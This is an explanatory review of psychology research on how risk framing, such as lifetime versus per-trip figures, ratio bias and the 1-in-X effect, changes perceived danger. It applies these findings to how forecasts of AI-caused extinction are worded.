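In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, even after expensive advertising campaigns, although most people knew that belts prevented injuries. Slovic and colleagues suspected that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. The chance of a disabling injury was only about 1 in 100,000 per trip, and the chance of a fatal accident was far lower. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years, which raised the chance of at least one disabling injury to about 33 percent and the chance of a fatal accident to about 1 percent.

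The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, the risk figures for either a single car trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people who read the single-trip figures thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who read the lifetime figures, 39 percent expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54 percent in the single-trip group and 78 percent in the lifetime group.

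These differences are too large to be luck, but the longer period may not have caused them. The single-trip group also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that wearing them was "quite important", so the experiment can't separate the effects of the numbers and the advice. Participants also only predicted their own behavior, and Slovic's team had "no assurance" that the new attitude would last after more safe trips.

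### The same flood over one year and 30

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found in two experiments that people perceived more danger from flooding when they read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over a single year.

Yadav, in *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*, repeated the experiments with students in Kanpur, India, and reported the results alongside the original ones. Participants imagined buying a house and rated the risk of living there from 1 to 10. In the larger of the two original studies, with more than 1,500 participants, the average rating was about 5.4 for a 1 percent chance each year and about 6.2 for a 26 percent chance within 30 years. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5, so Cohen's *d* was roughly 0.3, a fairly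 small effect. The gap was larger in Kanpur, where the averages were about 4.4 and 6.5, but only 122 students took part.

Both descriptions fit the same house. Anyone who converted one into the other would have given them the same rating, so many participants evidently used the number as given, without converting it. The ratings don't show whether people worry too little about 1 percent a year or too much about 26 percent in 30 years.

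Lengthening the period further seems to add little. Yadav also reports that ratings for a 33 percent chance within 40 years and a 55 percent chance within 80 years were nearly the same, both in Kanpur and in the original study.

A lifetime may be an especially useful period because people can imagine it as their own. In *Effects of risk framing on earthquake risk perception*, Henrich, McClure and Crozier (2015) described the danger to an imaginary city in five equivalent ways. For example, 1,600 deaths in 500 years and a 10 percent chance of 1,600 deaths in 50 years both average 3.2 deaths a year. People recognized the risk better when they read how many deaths to expect in a lifetime.

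### Does it change what people pay?

Participants can rate a danger higher without spending any money, so what they would pay for insurance is a harder test. In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) asked 320 Americans to imagine owning a $300,000 house with a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would cause $75,000 of damage. People who read only the yearly chance would pay an average of $58.30 a month for insurance, compared with an expected loss of $62.50 a month. The amount was not significantly different among people who also read that the chance of a flood over 30 years was about 26 percent.

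A third group got the 30-year figure together with photographs of floods and information about recent hurricanes. They would pay about $12.50 a month more than people who read only the yearly chance. The photographs and hurricane information probably caused most of the difference. This fits another result from Keller and colleagues, who found that photographs of flooded houses made people perceive more risk.

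Bradt's null result is weak evidence that the period doesn't matter, though. Each group had only about 80 people, so the study would miss an effect as small as the one Keller found on danger ratings about half the time. Participants who saw only the yearly chance were already willing to pay almost the expected loss, so they weren't neglecting the risk much. The policy also lasted only one year, and a buyer who cares about the coming year has no reason to pay more after learning the chance over 30 years.

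Other experiments did find an effect on choices. In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues asked people in an online survey to estimate how flood risk builds up over time and to make choices about it. Those who underestimated the cumulative risk took more risks. Telling people the cumulative risk improved their estimates and their choices.

Stating a risk over a longer period still makes people more willing to protect themselves when they make the same decision many times and usually see no harm, as drivers do. In six experiments with high stakes and payoffs that depended on participants' choices, the effect was about as large as before. This is more encouraging than the seat-belt researchers had reason to expect, and it suggests that a ten-year figure for AI risk may still influence people after many days without harm.

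### Why people don't do the sum themselves

The arithmetic is unfamiliar, and few people can work out 0.99 to the power of 30 in their heads. But the results from De La Maza and colleagues suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain the errors, because they weren't spread evenly around the right answer. One group severely underestimated the total and another moderately overestimated it.

Each error has a plausible cause. Adding 1 percent thirty times gives 30 percent instead of 26, a moderate overestimate. A person who repeats the yearly figure, or who has already dismissed it as practically zero, will get a total that is far too low. For example, someone who treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury on each trip as zero will also estimate zero risk over 40,000 trips. This split resembles the two clusters of bids in McClelland's insurance experiment.

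People may also see little reason to add up the risk over many trips, because they decide whether to wear a seat belt one trip at a time. A safety official who considers millions of trips knows that wider belt use will save lives. Slovic and colleagues thought this difference explained much of the frustration between officials and drivers, and that both views were reasonable.

People who are told the total risk over a long period find it somewhat implausible and so distrust the data behind it, according to *Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 article on how to depict accumulating risks. A driver who has never been hurt may not believe in a 33 percent chance of a disabling injury. AI forecasters usually state only the total, so a skeptical listener can't check it against a smaller yearly figure that might seem more believable.

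### When a longer period makes the danger seem remote

Stating a risk over a longer period gives a larger number but can also make the danger feel less urgent. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes an experiment by Chandran and Menon in which people read about the risk of catching mononucleosis, a viral illness. They rated the risk as higher when the text said it occurred "every day" than when it said "every year".

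One explanation is construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. Someone moving house next week thinks about packing boxes, while someone moving next year thinks about a new phase of life. On this account, a risk stated per day feels closer and more threatening than one stated per year.

This result is consistent with the flood studies. In those studies, the longer period came with a much larger percentage, 26 instead of 1, which apparently mattered more than any loss of urgency. If the percentage stays the same, a longer period should make people less worried, and rightly so, because the yearly risk is lower. A 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the century ought to worry people less about the next few years than a 10 percent chance by the end of the decade.

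Most adults can expect to be alive in ten years, and so can their children. A risk stated as a two-digit percentage "within the next decade" therefore covers a period that people can imagine living through. The risk could still sound remote to someone who takes this to mean "in ten years' time" and forgets that the danger might come sooner.

### Ten percent in a decade, 1 percent a year, or just 10 percent

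If the risk is the same every year, Evan Hubinger's forecast of more than 10 percent within the next decade means almost the same as "about 1 percent a year". Going by the flood studies, the ten-year version should seem more dangerous, because most listeners won't multiply 1 percent by ten. The yearly version should also leave more people completely unmoved, since some will treat 1 percent as zero.

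The gap is probably much smaller than tenfold. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives 10 percent about four times the weight of 1 percent, and that would apply only to people who ignored the period. In Keller's larger study, a percentage 26 times as large raised the danger rating by less than one point out of ten. If the effect on AI ratings is that large, an experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The wording should be "10 percent within the next decade", without Hubinger's "more than", so that the two versions are equivalent.

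The yearly version is arguably more alarming to anyone who thinks it through, because it has no end date. A risk of one percent a year comes to 63 percent over a century, whereas a ten-year forecast covers nothing after the tenth year. Few people are likely to make that calculation. Someone who sees the two versions from different experts may even conclude that one expert is ten times as worried as the other.

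People who hear of "a 10 percent chance of extinction" with no date have to assume a period. Someone who assumes ten years will take it for Hubinger's forecast, about 1 percent a year, while someone who assumes a century will understand about 0.1 percent a year. Adding "within the next decade" should hardly change how likely extinction seems overall, because the percentage is the same. It should have more effect on how soon people expect the danger and how quickly they want governments to act. The evidence for this is indirect, since the flood experiments gave every participant a period. A survey with only the question "How likely is it?" could easily miss the difference.

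## Do larger counts make the same chance look larger?

In 2008, Bonner and Newell compared how people judged the risk of cancer when they read that it kills 100 people every day and when they read that it kills 36,500 every year. People generally judged the risk as higher with the yearly figure, although a third responded the other way, according to *A methodological approach to ratio bias* (Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi, 2012). This is an example of ratio bias, the tendency to judge a chance as larger when it is expressed in larger numbers, such as "10 in 100" instead of "1 in 10". If ratio bias affects how people hear AI forecasts, a "100 in 1,000" chance of extinction should sound worse than a "10 in 100" chance, though both mean 10 percent.

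### The jelly-bean task

In 1992 the psychologists Lee Kirkpatrick and Seymour Epstein asked people to try to draw a red jelly bean without looking. One tray held 10 beans, 1 of them red, and the other held 100 beans, 10 of them red. Both trays gave a 10 percent chance of winning, but most people preferred the larger one, and some would pay to draw from it. *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007) describes a version in which a red bean won $8 and drawing from the large tray cost 10 cents. A 10 percent chance of $8 is worth 80 cents on average, so paying the 10 cents lowered the average gain to 70 cents, yet a substantial fraction of people chose the large tray.

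Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, then made the odds in the large tray worse while keeping 1 red bean in 10 in the small one. When the large tray had 9 in 100, 61 percent of participants chose it in one experiment and 54 percent in another. With 7 in 100, 40 percent chose it. With 5 in 100, half the small tray's chance of winning, 23 and 34 percent still did. Participants knew that the odds were worse but felt luckier with more red beans to draw. The effect was weaker when a red bean meant losing money, which matters for AI because extinction is a loss.

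Large numbers can also make a lucky result seem less surprising. In a 1989 study by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland, a child who loves chocolate chip cookies takes one from a jar, supposedly without peeking, and gets chocolate chip. People were more suspicious when the jar held 1 chocolate chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones than when it held 10 and 190.

### Deaths and dangerous patients

In 1997, Yamagishi found a similar effect with causes of death. People consistently rated the causes as riskier when they read the number of deaths per 10,000 people than when they read the number per 100. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice the first. The decimal may have contributed, since 0.14 of a death is hard to picture. But *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon* (Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval, 2009) cites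 another study in which people accepted less health risk when they read the number of cases in 1,000 than when they read the number in 100.

Format affects experts too. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged how dangerous patients were. They perceived much higher risk when the chance of violence was given as "2 out of 10" than as "20%". According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up article, the clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in the hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely".

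Larger numbers can't explain this result, because "2 out of 10" has smaller numbers than "20%", and "20 out of 100" has the same 20. Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to imagery. A reader of "20 out of 100 patients" can picture some of the 20 attacking someone, but "20%" doesn't bring any particular person to mind.

### Why might people prefer the larger tray?

Reyna and Brainerd, who developed fuzzy-trace theory, attribute ratio bias to denominator neglect, which means focusing on the number of bad (or winning) cases and giving too little attention to the total. They think the total is easy to neglect because it includes those cases. The 10 red beans are also part of the 100, so working out the proportion means counting them twice, once as red beans and once as part of the total. It is easier to notice that 10 red beans are more than 1.

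Some graphs may encourage this neglect. Graphs can make people more cautious than numbers do. Stone, Sieck and colleagues tested in *Foreground:background salience* whether this is because the graphs highlight the people harmed. An extreme case would be a drawing that shows the 10 people harmed as red figures and leaves out the 90 who are unharmed.

Epstein's explanation is a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into quick intuition and slow analysis. Intuition deals better with concrete things, such as ten beans, than with abstract relations, such as one tenth. A person can therefore calculate the odds correctly and still be drawn to the large tray. The theory fits the participants who knew they were choosing worse odds. Denominator neglect fits them less well, because they had evidently taken the total into account.

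The two theories make different predictions about high probabilities, such as 9 in 10 and 90 in 100. If people neglect denominators, they should still prefer the larger tray. Epstein's theory also holds that people intuitively understand small numbers better than large ones, so it predicts no clear preference. People can easily see that they will probably lose with 1 red bean in 10, which makes the small tray unattractive, and that they will probably win with 9 in 10, which offsets the appeal of 90 red beans. Both theories predict ratio bias for chances of 1, 10 and 20 percent, so reactions to the AI figures can't show which is right.

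Imagery best explains the clinicians' judgments, but it gives little reason to expect a difference between "10 in 100" and "100 in 1,000", since few readers will picture a hundred separate cases. A single case may be the easiest to picture, which could help explain why people tend to judge "1 in 20" likelier than "5 in 100", the reverse of ratio bias. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues write in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* that researchers don't yet know when each effect prevails.

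### How strong is the bias?

The numeracy experiment with jars of beans showed that ratio bias is much more common among people who are poor with numbers. According to The Psychologist, general intelligence didn't explain the difference. Peters suggests that highly numerate people can switch between "10%" and "10 of every 100", so the wording matters less to them. Format still affected the clinicians' judgments, so professional training isn't enough to remove the effect.

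The early jelly-bean experiments probably overstated the bias. In a typical version, the large tray never had the better odds, so anyone who chose it by mistake looked biased. Dale and colleagues had about 170 students each make 300 choices between virtual urns of 10 and 100 marbles. To correct the problem, they gave the large urn slightly better odds in about half of the choices and slightly worse odds in the rest. Lefebvre and colleagues included a similar check in an experiment with 78 students in Lyon.

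| | Chose the large urn when its odds were worse | Chose the small urn when its odds were worse |
|---|---|---|
| Dale and colleagues | 41 percent | 25 percent |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Lyon | 7 percent | 10 percent |

If students were only careless, the two columns should be about equal. In the first experiment they differ by 16 percentage points, so the bias was real. But many of the choices that earlier researchers would have counted as bias were ordinary mistakes. The results were similar whether about 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the marbles were winners, a range that includes two of the AI figures. The bias shrank with practice, which someone reading a single headline doesn't get.

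In Lyon the bias disappeared. When the odds were equal, students chose the large urn 47 percent of the time. One likely reason is that more money was at stake, since each student played one of the choices for a real prize of up to €120. Dale's team had paid at most 10 cents per winning marble, so a student who always chose correctly could expect to earn only 30 cents more over the whole session than one who chose at random. Those payments reduced mistakes but not the bias.

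Lefebvre and colleagues also suspect that earlier participants did what they thought the experimenter wanted. Researchers had often told them to follow their gut feeling and watched them choose. In another experiment, 166 students in Rotterdam answered a questionnaire, and the researchers took extra steps to keep those who played for money anonymous. When the odds were equal, 68 percent chose the large urn, compared with 23 percent when the large urn had 9 winners in 100 and 9 percent when it had 5 in 100. Students who had a chance of winning €80 were no less biased than those who only imagined the prize, so money alone doesn't explain the weaker effect.

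The wording of the problems may also have encouraged the bias. In one problem, people compared two samples of blood that had the same chance of transmitting HIV. The original text said that "somehow you feel that the chance of transmission is greater in one sample" and gave no option for "no preference". Passerini and colleagues gave this version to 40 students and a neutral version that included this option to 40 others. With the original text, 15 students chose the sample with larger numbers and 7 chose the other. With the neutral text, only 2 chose the sample with larger numbers, 9 chose the other, and the rest had no preference. In *The category size bias*, Perfecto, Nelson and Moore (2018) ran eleven studies of a related effect, in which an event seems more likely if it belongs to a large category. They concluded that confusing instructions may have caused the effect.

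These criticisms mostly concern people who see both ratios at once and can check that they are equal. A newspaper reader usually sees only one. Lefebvre and colleagues also tested this situation, using three ratios that a writer might use for a 10 percent chance of extinction. Each student in Lyon saw the chance of winning a prize written as "1/10", "10/100" or "100/1000", and chose between the gamble and various sure amounts. Scaled to a prize of €100, students valued the gamble at an average of €14.50, €12.65 and €12.94 respectively, which gives no sign that larger numbers made winning seem likelier. However, each group had only 20 to 29 people, enough to reliably detect a large effect (Cohen's *d* of about 0.8) but not a small one, and the gamble involved winning money rather than dying.

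### Ten in a hundred what?

Replacing "10 percent" with "10 in 100" is the change in wording most likely to make extinction seem more probable, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. The clinicians and the less numerate participants in Peters's experiment both responded to this kind of change. Changing "10 in 100" to "100 in 1,000" should matter less, and perhaps not at all. If its effect were a *d* of 0.2, an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

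Yamagishi's result suggests that a 10 percent chance given as "1,000 in 10,000" could sound worse than a 20 percent chance given as "20 in 100". That seems unlikely for anyone who reads both, but it could happen if each person sees only one figure and pays little attention to the total.

All these predictions assume that a writer can turn the AI figures into counts. A psychiatric patient's risk is easy to express as a count, because "20 out of 100" refers to similar patients. But there is only one humanity, so the writer has to find something else to count, and that choice can change the meaning.

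A count of people describes a different event from a chance of extinction, even though people are the obvious thing to count. "AI will kill 10 in 100 people" means that about 800 million people will certainly die and everyone else will live. A 10 percent chance of extinction means that humanity will probably survive but that everyone may die. The average number of deaths is the same in both cases.

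Expressing a risk as a number of experts also changes its meaning. "10 in 100 experts expect extinction" could be true even if the other 90 thought extinction impossible, and it would be false if all 100 put the chance at 10 percent.

A writer could instead count forecasts. When a reliable weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 10 of every 100 such days. An AI forecaster's 10 percent could likewise mean that about 10 of every 100 events they give that chance will happen. This preserves the meaning, but most of the 100 would have to be ordinary events, such as elections or product launches, and a good record on those is little evidence that the forecaster is right about extinction.

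The closest match is probably "AI causes human extinction in 10 of 100 possible futures". But nobody has counted these futures, and a reader might think the figure comes from a simulation or some other measurement. "100 in 1,000 possible futures" could make this worse by suggesting a larger study. Readers who find the second version more alarming might do so because they trust the number more, not because they neglect the denominator.

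Futures are also harder to picture than patients. A clinician has met patients like the ones in the experiment and may have seen one become violent, but nobody has seen a world after human extinction. If frequencies frighten people by evoking images, "10 of 100 possible futures" should add less fear than "10 of 100 patients" did. A writer could describe what happens in one of the ten futures, but the description might cause more of the fear than the count does.

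Writers can avoid inventing possible futures by comparing extinction with something people can count. For example, they could say the forecaster thinks extinction is as likely as drawing a red bean from a tray of 100 beans, 10 of them red. This makes clear that the forecaster is stating a degree of belief, but the writer still has to choose the size of the tray. If Kirkpatrick and Epstein's result applies here, extinction should seem slightly more likely with that tray than with a tray of 10 beans, 1 of them red.

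## Does "1 in 10" sound worse than "10 percent"?

Larger counts don't always make a chance look larger. People who see only one ratio usually judge the same chance to be higher when it is written as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100" or "5 in 50", which psychologists call the 1-in-X effect.

Most experiments on the effect compare two ratios, but journalists writing about AI more often choose between "1 in 10" and "10 percent". A result for one comparison may not hold for the other.

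### The first experiments

*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) reported seven experiments with Italian volunteers, each of whom saw only one format. In the first, 63 patients on a maternity ward imagined that they had booked a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria there was "1 in 200", and the others read that it was "5 in 1,000". On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the probability 3.8 on average for "1 in 200" and 3.1 for "5 in 1,000". Average worry was 5.2 for the first group and 4.2 for the second. Both groups thought malaria was about equally severe.

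In the next experiments, "1 in 12" also got higher ratings than "10 in 120", even though the second number has one more digit than the first in both. This suggests that people didn't judge "5 in 1,000" to be smaller just because of the wider gap in digits between its two numbers. A larger second number doesn't seem to be enough to lower ratings either, since "3 in 48" and "10 in 160" got similar ratings, as did "2 in 5" and "40 in 100". The effect therefore seems to require a 1 as the first number. However, the last two comparisons involved only 66 and 87 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than a Cohen's *d* of about 0.6.

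One experiment compared "1 in 10" with "10 in 100", two ways a writer might express a 10 percent chance of extinction. Its 192 participants read about a pregnant 45-year-old woman whose risk of having a child with Down syndrome was given as one of the two ratios. On an 11-point scale, they rated the risk 7.4 on average for "1 in 10" and 5.6 for "10 in 100". Half the participants also saw a grid of icons showing how many of the children would be affected, and their ratings were almost the same for both ratios, at 5.9 and 6.0. If the grid gave people a more accurate impression, then "1 in 10" made the risk seem too high, while "10 in 100" was about right.

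Fifty-six Italian doctors gave "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000" the same average rating, 4.5. Daily practice with such ratios may remove the effect, but there were too few doctors to rule out a difference of 0.7 points, the same as among the maternity patients.

### How large is the effect?

*Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no statistically significant effect. A single experiment can easily miss a modest effect, so the researchers combined their results with the original ones, which gave 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. The average effect was 0.42 in Hedges' *g*, a measure almost identical to Cohen's *d*, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.54. The effect was real but smaller than the first experiments had suggested.

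The size of the effect depends heavily on how people answer. Participants in *1-in-X bias* (2018) imagined trips on which they might catch malaria, Ebola, flu or Lyme disease, with risks from 1 in 83 to 1 in 3. In one experiment, they answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and the effect was fairly large, at 0.63. In the other four, they answered with a number, and the average effect was 0.19. Only one of those four effects was statistically significant by itself.

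The format apparently changes people's impression of a risk more than it changes the number they would give if asked. People who read "1 in 13" can try to work out the right answer when asked for a number, but they have no right answer to work out when asked to rate the risk from "extremely low" to "extremely high".

In their numerical answers, participants also overestimated the risk more when they read a 1-in-X ratio (by 6.0 percentage points on average) than when they read the equivalent ratio with larger numbers (by 3.5 points).

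People with poor numeracy overestimated more than others whatever the format, but the choice of ratio affected them no more than it affected anyone else. This makes the 1-in-X effect different from ratio bias, which is much more common among people who are poor with numbers. Being good at arithmetic therefore probably won't protect a reader from the 1-in-X effect.

### From ratings to choices

Sirota and Juanchich asked 1,912 people in the UK what they would do about a risk. Some could cancel the trip to Kenya. Others had arthritis, and their doctor had suggested a steroid that can cause depression or hallucinations. (Britain's National Health Service gave the chance of these side effects as 1 in 20 on its website, while the drug's leaflet gave it as 5 in 100.)

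| Decision | Ratios compared | Chose to avoid the risk, 1-in-X | Chose to avoid the risk, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the trip | 1 in 13, 10 in 130 | 39 percent | 31 percent |
| Refuse the steroid | 1 in 20, 5 in 100 | 53 percent | 41 percent |
| Refuse the steroid | 1 in 20, 10 in 200 | 58 percent | 57 percent |

Across the three experiments, the 1-in-X format led about 7 more people in 100 to avoid the risk. The article says 12, but that doesn't fit the percentages it reports. In the third experiment, the format made almost no difference. This weaker result could be due to chance, or to the participants being more typical of the British population than those in the first two experiments.

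These participants' choices had no consequences for them, so in 2023 Pighin and colleagues gave 1,039 people £1 each that they could lose. Participants could either give up a few pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound, an average loss of 5 pence. The researchers described the chance as either "1 in 20" or "5 in 100". The table shows the experiments in which people chose without first rating the probability.

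| Description of the lottery | Sure loss | Chose the lottery, "1 in 20" | Chose the lottery, "5 in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 5 pence | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| Tickets drawn from a bowl | 5 pence | 29 percent | 46 percent |
| Tickets, with a picture | 5 pence | 47 percent | 68 percent |
| Tickets, with a picture | 6 pence | 55 percent | 73 percent |
| Tickets, with a picture | 7 pence | 74 percent | 70 percent |

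In four of the five experiments, people were more willing to risk the pound when the chance of losing it was "5 in 100". The difference disappeared when avoiding the lottery cost 7 pence. One explanation is that the format matters only when the options are about equally good. But the difference may have disappeared by chance, because each experiment had only about 130 people and a statistical test across the three experiments with pictures didn't confirm that the difference depended on the price.

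The 2023 article describes a study by Savadori and colleagues in which people were less willing to vacation in a country where "1 in 3811" people had COVID-19 than in one where "26 out of 100,000" did, which is nearly the same rate. It also cites Jie's 2022 comparison of formats during the pandemic as a sign that the size of the effect varies.

### Ratios and percentages

None of the 2011 experiments included a percentage, though later articles sometimes cite them as evidence that 1-in-X ratios also sound worse than percentages. The 2014 meta-analysis also compares two kinds of ratio.

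In *The Effect of Different Graphical and Numerical Likelihood Formats on Perception*, Oudhoff and Timmermans (2015) showed 192 people a series of lotteries. Each person read the chances as percentages, as numbers out of 100 or as 1-in-X ratios, and rated how likely they seemed on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 3.31 for percentages, 3.30 for numbers out of 100 and 4.38 for 1-in-X ratios. People were also keenest to enter a lottery described in the 1-in-X format. They processed this format fastest, in 5.65 seconds compared with 6.50 for percentages, so confusion probably doesn't explain the higher ratings.

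*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found a much larger difference. In one of its experiments, nearly 1,800 people in the UK imagined learning their own chance of dying if infected. They rated five chances on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", recorded as 0 to 100. For chances of 1, 5, 12 and 20 percent, every kind of ratio seemed riskier than the equivalent percentage.

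| Format | Average rating, compared with the percentage |
|---|---|
| "x in 100" | about 10 points higher |
| "x in 1000" | about 13 points higher |
| "1 in x" | about 30 points higher |

These chances include both the low and the high AI figure, so the result seems to apply almost directly to AI, although the slider may have exaggerated the difference. A person who reads "20%" could move it a fifth of the way along without thinking about whether 20 percent is a high risk of death. The researchers suspected this, so they had another group rate the percentages on an 11-point scale. The answers were similar except at 20 percent, which makes the result for the high AI figure the least trustworthy. The other results remain uncertain too, because people can also convert a percentage directly into a point on an 11-point scale.

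A 1 percent chance is "1 in 100" in both the "1 in x" and the "x in 100" format, so those two groups should have read the same words. Yet their average ratings differed by at least 17 points. The other figures in the series might explain the gap. The "x in 100" group saw 1 in 100 next to 5, 12 and 20 in 100, which makes it look small. The "1 in x" group saw it among ratios such as 1 in 20 and 1 in 5, where the smaller chance has the larger number. A newspaper reader who sees a single figure for AI has no such series, so the difference between formats may be well below 30 points.

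Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed health studies published up to 2020. They rated as strong the evidence that 1-in-X ratios increase perceived probability or worry. Sixteen findings showed the effect, and six of at least moderate quality didn't. The rating combines comparisons with other ratios and with percentages, so it is less informative about percentages alone. In two of the findings, from a study by Wu and colleagues, 1-in-X sounded worse than a percentage only at some probabilities and only after some emotional cues.

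The review also found strong evidence that people react about the same way to percentages and to numbers out of 100 or 1,000. Oudhoff and Timmermans's results fit this, but the later COVID-19 experiment and the clinicians' judgments of psychiatric patients don't. The evidence for a difference between "1 in 10" and "10 percent" is stronger than the evidence for a difference between "10 in 100" and "10 percent".

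Format also affects the numbers people give. The COVID-19 researchers described five imaginary people and asked participants to estimate each one's chance of dying if infected. Estimates were highest when participants answered in percentages, lower out of 100 and lowest out of 1,000. If percentages sound mild, people may need a larger one to express the same concern. Survey respondents may therefore give higher estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI when they answer in percentages than when they answer out of 1,000.

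### Why ratio bias points the other way

Ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect mostly come from different tasks, which helps explain why they seem to contradict each other. In the jelly-bean experiments, people saw two trays side by side, and the obvious difference was the number of red beans. In a typical 1-in-X experiment, people see only one ratio and judge how large it is. In the terms of Hsee and colleagues, ratio bias mostly appears in joint evaluation and the 1-in-X effect in separate evaluation.

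The lottery experiments with pictures support this explanation. Participants saw either 20 tickets with 1 losing or 100 tickets with 5 losing, much like the two trays of beans. Because each participant saw only one set, the single losing ticket made them warier than the five did. Lefebvre's students in Lyon also saw only one ratio, and they valued a "1/10" chance of winning slightly more than "10/100", though those groups were too small to prove much.

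Yamagishi's study of causes of death looks like an exception, because people judged each cause by itself and still gave higher ratings to the larger numbers. Pighin and colleagues point out that he mentioned the total, 100 or 10,000, only at the start of each session. Participants then saw a list of death counts and could easily forget the total.

In an experiment by Yamaguchi, participants compared the formats directly but still thought a threat more probable when it would affect 1 person in 10 than when it would affect 10 in 100. Yamaguchi suggested that people feel safer in a larger group. So whether people see one ratio or two usually, but not always, indicates which effect to expect. Newspapers rarely print "1 in 10" next to "10 in 100", so the 1-in-X effect is more relevant to how people read about AI.

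### Is one case easier to imagine?

Researchers haven't settled what causes the 1-in-X effect. The best-supported explanation is that people can easily imagine a single case. Oudhoff and Timmermans found that people could picture an event more easily when its chance was given in the 1-in-X format. This would also explain why "2 in 5" had no advantage over "40 in 100", even though 2 is a small, simple number. But if imagination were responsible, one might expect more concrete descriptions to strengthen the effect on choices, and Pighin's lottery experiments didn't find that they did.

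Another suggestion is that people associate the 1-in-X format with serious risks because they usually see it used for them. According to *1-in-X bias*, about 80 percent of family doctors preferred 1-in-X ratios for telling pregnant women about risks to the baby. But this association doesn't explain why the format also made lotteries more attractive, since winning a prize isn't a serious risk. Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who has called for doctors to stop using the format, suggests that people take a different gist from it than from other formats.

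If "1 in 10" sounds worse than "10 percent" because people picture one unlucky person, the effect may not extend to "a 1 in 10 chance of human extinction," where the 1 doesn't stand for a person. The lottery results suggest that the effect doesn't require a person, since a losing ticket was enough, but a ticket is still easier to picture than one possible future out of ten.

### Comparing two risks

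The 1-in-X format causes a different problem when people compare risks, because a larger second number means a smaller chance. Someone reading quickly may think an expert who says "1 in 100" is more worried than one who says "1 in 10". Percentages avoid this mistake because a larger percentage means a larger chance.

The 1-in-X format also distorts the differences between risks. Going from 1 to 10 percent adds 9 percentage points, and going from 10 to 20 percent adds 10. In the 1-in-X format, the first increase lowers X from 100 to 10, while the second lowers it only from 10 to 5. A reader who looks only at X could conclude that 1 in 10 and 1 in 5 are nearly the same.

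The choice of format seems to have influenced real donors. Pighin and colleagues describe an experiment by Suk and colleagues (2022) in which people could donate part of their earnings to one of two medical campaigns. One would reduce a death rate "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667", and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". The improvement is the same, but more people chose the first campaign, and it received larger donations on average. Suk and colleagues attribute this to which number changes. In the first description the denominator rises by 486, and in the second the numerator falls by 40.

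If that is right, the format could make one AI policy look better and another look worse. Cutting the risk from 10 to 1 percent would sound more impressive as "from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100", where the second number changes by 90, than as "from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100", where the first number changes by 9. Cutting it from 20 to 10 percent, a slightly larger reduction in percentage points, would sound less impressive as "from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10", a change of 5, than as "from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100", a change of 10.

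The 2023 article cites an experiment by Cuite and colleagues (2008) as evidence that people also struggle to calculate with 1-in-X ratios. Suppose a reader wants the average of two expert estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 5. Averaging 100 and 5 gives about 1 in 52, or 2 percent. The correct answer is 10.5 percent, which is easy to see once the estimates are written as 1 percent and 20 percent.

*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with ratios that share a denominator, such as 1 in 100 and 20 in 100. It found weak or insufficient evidence on most other questions about how well people use different formats.

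### 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5

The experiments in *1-in-X bias* avoided ratios such as 1 in 10 because participants could convert them to percentages too easily. All three AI figures are easy to convert, so the effect may be smaller for them than for 1 in 13. Ease of conversion should matter most when a survey asks for a number, because nearly everyone who knows how to convert "1 in 10" to a percentage will answer 10.

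It seems that a person can know that 1 in 10 is 10 percent and still find one form more alarming than the other. "1 in 10" sounded clearly worse than "10 in 100" in the Down syndrome experiment, and "1 in 20" often sounded worse than "5 in 100" in the experiments on steroids and lotteries, even though these ratios are easy to convert.

The effect is probably modest but not trivial. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the average effect in the 2014 meta-analysis would be a difference of about 8 points. Under the flat weighting curve that Suter and colleagues found for side effects, doubling the stated chance from 10 to 20 percent would raise the rating by only about 3.5 points. If both results apply to AI, a person who reads "1 in 10" could be more alarmed than one who reads "20 in 100".

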